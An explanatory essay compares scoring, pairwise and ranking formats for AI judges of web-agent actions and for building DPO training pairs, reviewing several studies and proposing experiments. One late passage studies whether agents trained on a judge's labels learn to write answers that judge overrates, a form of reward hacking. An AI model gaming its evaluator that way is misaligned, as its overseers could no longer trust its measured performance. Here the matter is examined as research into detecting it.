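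Rollouts are slow. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model needs three to six seconds to reason and act once. At that speed, running 100 ten-step rollouts for each of four clicks would take three to seven hours for a single page if they ran one after another. *ProAct* saves time by continuing each rollout with random actions, but this changes the policy and therefore the values. An agent that clicked at random would almost never complete a booking, so all four clicks would appear nearly worthless.

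As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have checked all three formats against action values measured by many rollouts from the same state. Yu's moon-lander test comes close, but its judges did not have to predict anything. Li and colleagues, in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, tested decisions made before the action, but only against labeled answers. When the correct element of a web page was among up to 16 candidates, the best method that saw all the candidates together found it 26.3 percent of the time, compared with 23.2 percent for the best method that scored them separately. With up to 64 candidates, separate scoring was slightly ahead, at 16.4 percent compared with 15.3 percent.

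Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, did use rollouts, having a model continue each of about 5,000 partial solutions to mathematics problems 20 times. They tested a value estimator from a standard training method. Its average error on new problems was 0.161, barely better than the 0.164 from giving every step of a problem the same average success rate. Part of both errors comes from the measurement, since a success rate estimated from 20 rollouts is off by about 0.09 on average when the true rate is one half. The study measured state values and tested trained estimators rather than judges in different formats.

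The saved pages proposed earlier for testing planners could settle the question if the experimenters also varied the information given to the judge. They would test each format with the same token budget under three conditions: with the current page alone, with a predicted next page for each click, and with the real next page. The judge would also answer factual questions, such as whether changing the party size resets the time.

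The fourth view predicts that the formats would differ little under each condition, and that better information would improve all of them. If the pairwise format kept a clear lead with the real next pages, comparing would help for some reason other than prediction. If a judge knew that the time resets but recognized A as the better click only in a comparison, comparing would be helping it use knowledge it already had.

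The measured success rate of a judge's chosen click is a fair estimate as long as the judge has not seen the rollouts, but the highest measured rate on each page tends to be too high because of luck. If all four clicks had a true success rate of 0.60, the best result after 100 runs each would average about 0.65. The experimenters could avoid this by using half the runs to identify the best click and the other half to estimate its value. They should also report accuracy separately for pairs of clicks with similar values and pairs with very different ones. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) proves that, for one way of estimating action values, the expected order of two actions is correct when the gap between them exceeds a threshold set by the estimator's error, but the proof does not cover closer pairs.

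The experimenters could also check whether the judge ranks a click higher when the agent proposes it more often.

These values would apply to an agent that continues without a judge. If the judge also chose the later clicks, the policy would change and the experimenters would need new rollouts.

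## Which format makes better training data

A developer can also collect a judge's verdicts in advance and train the agent to favor the actions the judge preferred, instead of consulting the judge at every step. The training example is usually a preference pair, which consists of a state, a preferred action and a rejected action. All three formats can produce such pairs, but they produce different ones.

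### From judgments to pairs

With scores, the program forms a pair whenever two actions' scores differ by at least a chosen threshold. With comparisons, each verdict is already a pair. With a ranking, the program pairs every action with each one below it. On the booking page, this gives:

| Format | Judge's answers | Pairs | Clicks A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, threshold of 1 point | Scores of 4, 4, 2 and 1 | 5 | They tie, so the program discards the pair |
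| Pairwise, no ties allowed | Six verdicts | 6 | A wins 59 percent of the time |
| Listwise | One order of four clicks | 6 | A comes before B 59 percent of the time |

A coarse scale also treats similar gaps differently. If the program requires a difference of two points, it keeps the preference for B over C, where the true gap is 0.27, but drops the preference for C over D, where the gap is 0.25. Taking the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would break the tie between A and B and reduce both problems.

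Forced choices keep the close pair, A and B, but often in the wrong order. The percentages in the table assume a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model, or the Plackett-Luce model for rankings, with the log-odds of success as hidden values. In either format, this judge misorders 1.1 of the six pairs on average, and A and B account for more than a third of those errors. Errors in a ranking come in clusters; for example, putting D first creates three wrong pairs at once.

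Discarding ties can also lower the agent's chance of success. If training eliminates C and D but leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, the agent picks A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent, and its chance of success is 0.652. If training instead makes the agent always follow one forced verdict, its chance of success averages 0.667. Choosing by coin toss would also improve on 0.652, giving 0.66, because this agent started out favoring B, the worse click. If it had favored A by the same odds, discarding the tie would give 0.668, and following the noisy verdict would not help.

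### What DPO learns from a pair

DPO, the method that Agent Q used, trains the agent on these pairs without a separate model of rewards. For a state s with preferred action a⁺ and rejected action a⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log[π(a⁺ | s) / π₀(a⁺ | s)] − β log[π(a⁻ | s) / π₀(a⁻ | s)])

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy before training, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. Each logarithm measures how much more likely training has made an action. The loss falls when the preferred action's logarithm increases more than the rejected action's.

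For the pair A over C, with β at 0.1, both logarithms are zero before training and the loss is 0.693. If training raises A's probability from 30 to 40 percent and lowers C's from 20 to 10 percent, the quantity in parentheses becomes 0.098 and the loss falls to 0.645.

The loss contains no information about how much better A is, so at the start, a label of A over B changes the agent as much as a label of A over D. If every label for a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap grows until training ends or conflicting examples stop it. If 59 percent of the labels favor A and 41 percent favor B, the loss is lowest when the quantity in parentheses is 0.358, the difference in their log-odds. The agent can therefore learn the right gap from noisy labels, but only if the noise follows the assumed formula and the agent is trained on many labels for the same or similar choices.

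Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that a model trained with DPO can be read as a Q-function. They treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The policy that best balances reward against staying close to π₀ then satisfies

π\*(a | s) = exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / β)

Taking logarithms gives β log π\* = Q\* − V\*, so the model's log-probabilities are action values minus the value of the state. In this sense, every language model is the Q-function of some reward, and DPO fits the reward that best explains the preferences. The total reward of a text is V\* at its starting point plus the sum of β log(π\*/π₀) over its tokens. When two texts start from the same prompt, V\* cancels out of the comparison, which gives the DPO loss.

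Applying Agent Q's theorem to the booking example gives a β log(π\*/π₀) of 0.068 for action A and −0.012 for action B. The difference equals the true gap of 0.08, but preferences alone can't recover the actions' absolute values.

The result relies on the strong assumptions that the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with total reward as the hidden value, and that both texts start from the same state. The proof also relies on a chosen token simply being added to the text, whereas a click leads to a page that the website controls. Q\* describes an agent that then acts optimally under the same penalty for leaving π₀, rather than one that continues as usual.

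A model trained with DPO may also apply the values it learns too narrowly. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with reward models that had a separate output for the score, using the same data, loss and starting models. The DPO-type models relied more on the exact words of a response and usually did worse on paraphrased or translated responses. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds of model. An agent trained with DPO might give "open the party-size menu" a higher value than its paraphrase "change the number of guests".

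### Models that label their own data

In self-rewarding training, one model writes the answers, judges them and learns from its own judgments. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which introduced the method in 2024, used an additive prompt to score each answer out of five. A 2025 successor, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model compare individual reasoning steps instead.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested how reliable such labels are. In each of three rounds, the small model Mistral-7B wrote several answers to each request and scored them one at a time. The researchers then paired answers with unequal scores and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. After training, an answer can be judged either by a score the model writes or by the model's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀),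 which a program computes.

The implicit reward and the written scores disagreed on 48 to 52 percent of pairs in every round, about as often as they would by chance. They disagreed almost as often on pairs the model had just learned from. Zhou and colleagues explain that the implicit reward on those pairs stays close to the previous round's labels, so the disagreement mostly reflects changes in the written scores. Some of those changes could be improvements, but when about half the labels reverse, there is little reason to trust either round's labels.

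Their remedy trains the two signals to agree and uses only the pairs where they already agree. It improved the model's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark by 14 percent. But it also switched the judge from scores to comparisons, averaged four prompts and penalized long answers, so the gain does not show which format gives better labels. Checking for agreement also cannot catch a mistake that both signals share.

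### Robots that learn from scores and comparisons

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the formats more directly. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, judged how close pictures of a simulated task were to the goal. In one version it compared two pictures at a time, and the experimenters fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to its preferences. In the other it scored each picture from 0 to 1, and they trained the reward model to predict the scores. A separate agent then learned to maximize the reward.

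Comparisons led to better agents than scores did on all seven tasks, which included opening a drawer and folding a cloth. On six of them, the agents trained on comparisons did at least as well as agents trained on preferences from the simulator's reward. Klissarov and colleagues also found an advantage for preferences in other environments.

The judge made more mistakes when two pictures showed similar progress. It could answer that there was no difference, and the program discarded those pairs. The scoring version failed on the drawer task, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because most of the scores were 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 for every picture.

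*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. The judge rated one segment of behavior at a time on a short scale such as "bad", "average" and "good". With the same number of queries, this method beat RL-VLM-F and the other baselines on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks, and did about as well as RL-VLM-F on the drawer task. RL-VLM-F almost completely failed on the household tasks, where the budget allowed only 75 comparisons per task.

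Luu and colleagues had also corrected the imbalance in ratings that spoiled the earlier scores. Early in training, nearly every attempt is bad, so all the examples in a batch may have the same rating. They made sure that each batch included every rating, gave rare ratings more weight and used a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Each change helped, and the new loss helped most. Comparisons need less correction because one bad attempt can still be better than another.

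The two studies suggest that scores failed in RL-VLM-F partly because of how the program learned from them. The studies do not show that ratings are better labels, because Luu's method also used new prompts and, on complex tasks, showed the judge several images and actions at once. Performance fell on both tasks where the experimenters tried a finer scale, with four ratings instead of two or three.

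### When people provide the labels

Models produced all the labels in those two studies, but Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected labels from both people and GPT-3.5-Turbo for *Peering Through Preferences*. Annotators rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The table gives percentages of pairs, based on 500 comparisons by people and 42,000 by the model.

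| Result | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0 | 49.1 |
| Opposite winners | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| Tied ratings | 40.8 | 57.4 |

The formats gave different results for almost 60 percent of pairs, but most of those differences involved a tie. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer 66 percent of the time for people and 62 percent for the model. Changing the format therefore affects which pairs enter the training data and, less often, which answer the agent learns to prefer.

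Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B, and people judged the choices against answers from a stronger model. When people compared answers directly, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9 percent of the time, the ratings-trained model's choice 39.2 percent and the comparison-trained model's choice 45.1 percent. When people rated answers instead, the ratings-trained model's choice gained 5 points over a random answer and the comparison-trained model's choice gained 4.3.

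Each kind of label did better under its own kind of evaluation, although the lead under ratings was tiny. The comparison data also contained nearly twice as many labels and cost four times as much. A developer of an agent that books tables can avoid part of this problem by counting correct bookings instead of asking for ratings or preferences.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) matched the data more closely and used only human labels. Annotators rated two answers to the same prompt, then had to say which was better and by how much, and they could not call two valid answers a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They removed pairs with wide disagreement and another 22 percent whose average rounded to zero, so they discarded close pairs even though annotators had been forced to choose.

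The comparisons still contained information that the ratings lacked. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5 percent had a consistent winner. Overall, though, the two kinds of label matched far better than Bansal's did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in ratings. One likely reason is that the same annotators gave both labels in one sitting.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B and measured how often each preferred the better answer on RewardBench:

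| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies a pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the annotators found the preferred answer. On the booking page, preferring A to D would count three times as much as preferring A to B. With this weighting, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons were almost equally good, and using both was slightly better. The benefit of weighting was less clear when the experimenters trained a chat model directly with DPO. The model's score on one benchmark rose from 40.4 to 41.0, well within the standard error of about 1.7, so recording the strength of a preference may matter less for DPO than the reward-model results suggest.

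### Pairs for single steps

An agent's training data can also come from action values estimated by search. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, ran Monte Carlo tree search on a simulated shop and on questions that required looking up facts. At each step of the most successful path in each search tree, they paired the action taken with the alternative that had the lowest estimated Q-value. They then used DPO to train a separate small model on these pairs, and that model chose among the actions an agent proposed. An agent based on Phi-3-mini improved by 103 percent on the shopping tasks and 75 percent on the questions.

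On the booking page, this method would usually give the pair A over D or B over D. Such pairs are rarely wrong because the gaps are large, but the agent never learns from them to choose A over B. The search also stops at the first complete success. If that success came after click C, the pair would be C over D, which is in the right order but encourages a weak click.

In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a language model's rankings instead. Their agent answers questions by searching a collection of documents. At each step, GPT-4o ranked several possible next actions. It favored answering if the evidence was already sufficient, and otherwise favored precise queries that did not repeat earlier ones. DPO on preference pairs built from these rankings raised the main agent's average score by 3.9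 points.

They also trained critics, models that score proposed actions, on labels from different sources. On one set of questions, an agent scored 57.9 when guided by a critic trained on GPT-4o's rankings, 55.6 with one trained only on final outcomes, and 49.6 with one trained on labels from rollouts.

This failure is surprising because rollouts estimate Q directly. Xiong and colleagues explain that the agent sometimes knows the answer already, so a useless query can still lead to success. The query's measured Q would be high and correct for that question, but the critic would learn nothing about searching from that label. Accurate action values are therefore not always the best training labels when the agent later faces questions it cannot answer from memory. The experiment did not test having GPT-4o score each action alone, so it is not evidence that rankings are better than scores.

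Comparisons can also serve as rewards without becoming DPO pairs. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) trained search agents by having them attempt each question eight times and rewarding each attempt relative to the group. If all eight answers are equally right or wrong, their rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from them. This happened in 41 to 48 percent of groups.

ARBOR adds a reward for how well the agent searched. A judge compares pairs of complete attempts on general criteria, such as whether the agent stopped once it had enough evidence. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The program averages each attempt's results, subtracts the group average, scales down negative values and adds a tenth of the result to the ordinary reward. The comparisons don't measure how good the group is as a whole, but that does no harm here because this kind of training only uses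 differences within a group.

The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions for agents of three sizes.

| Reward | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 55.6 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Plus a rating from 1 to 10 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| Plus comparisons, with criteria used once | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| Plus comparisons, with reusable criteria | 59.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |

Comparisons did better than ratings at every size, even when the program used its criteria only once. But the criteria also differed. For ratings, a model wrote them from the question and the correct answer, while for comparisons it wrote them after seeing stronger and weaker attempts. The judge also compared whole attempts rather than candidate actions, so it did not have to predict where an action would lead.

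### Whether the agent inherits the judge's bias

DPO trains the same way on a pair whether the ranking reflects the actions' value or their wording. Random ranking mistakes partly cancel out over many pages, but a consistent preference for confident explanations pushes every update in the same direction. The agent can learn this preference because it writes the explanations along with the actions.

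If the program shuffles the candidates, position bias adds noise that weakens the labels, but it doesn't teach the agent a new habit, because the agent does not see where the judge's prompt listed its action.

Both groups that trained robots warn that a judge's bias could pass to the agent, but neither measured it. ARBOR offers indirect evidence on whether this happens. The same model, Qwen-Plus, judged the attempts during training and the final answers afterward, so the agents might have learned to produce answers that Qwen-Plus rates too highly. When Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge the final answers instead, the gains over training on final answers were 3.6, 4.0 and 1.9 points, almost the same as before. A quirk of Qwen-Plus is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, but this test would not reveal a bias that both judges share.

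Labels alone do not determine how an agent's habits change in training, which makes it hard to measure what the agent inherits from them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the chat model's answers averaged about 1,730 characters before training. DPO on the human preferences shortened them to about 1,500, while reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same collection of labels lengthened them to 2,200.

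The distractor experiments of Tripathi and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons would pass on more of the judge's bias than training on scores, because assertive or wordy replies changed the judge's comparisons more often than its scores. None of the training studies tested this. Checking the judge against real results should limit the bias. V1's joint training did this by using program tests to determine the rewards for both solutions and judgments.

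### A comparison that would isolate the labels

The saved pages with measured success rates could also be used to compare the formats fairly as training data. The experimenters would turn one judge's answers in each format into preference pairs, then train copies of one agent on each set with identical DPO settings and several random seeds. They would train another copy on pairs based on the measured success rates. They would then count the correct bookings each agent makes on new sites without a judge.

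Researchers should test the formats twice, once with every pair that each format yields and once with only the pairs of clicks that all the formats cover. If comparisons won only the first test, their advantage would come from including pairs that scores leave tied. If they won both, their labels would be more accurate or their mistakes less harmful. Adding the size of each score gap to the loss would show whether scores lose their advantage when the program keeps only which click scored higher.

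To measure how much of the judge's bias each agent learned, the experimenters could rewrite a random half of the explanations in a more assertive tone, so that tone had no connection with success. After training, they would count how often each agent wrote assertively and how often it chose a worse click. The agent trained on measured success rates would be the baseline. If the agent trained on comparisons became more assertive than the one trained on scores, and both exceeded the baseline, the format would have affected how much of the bias the agent learned.
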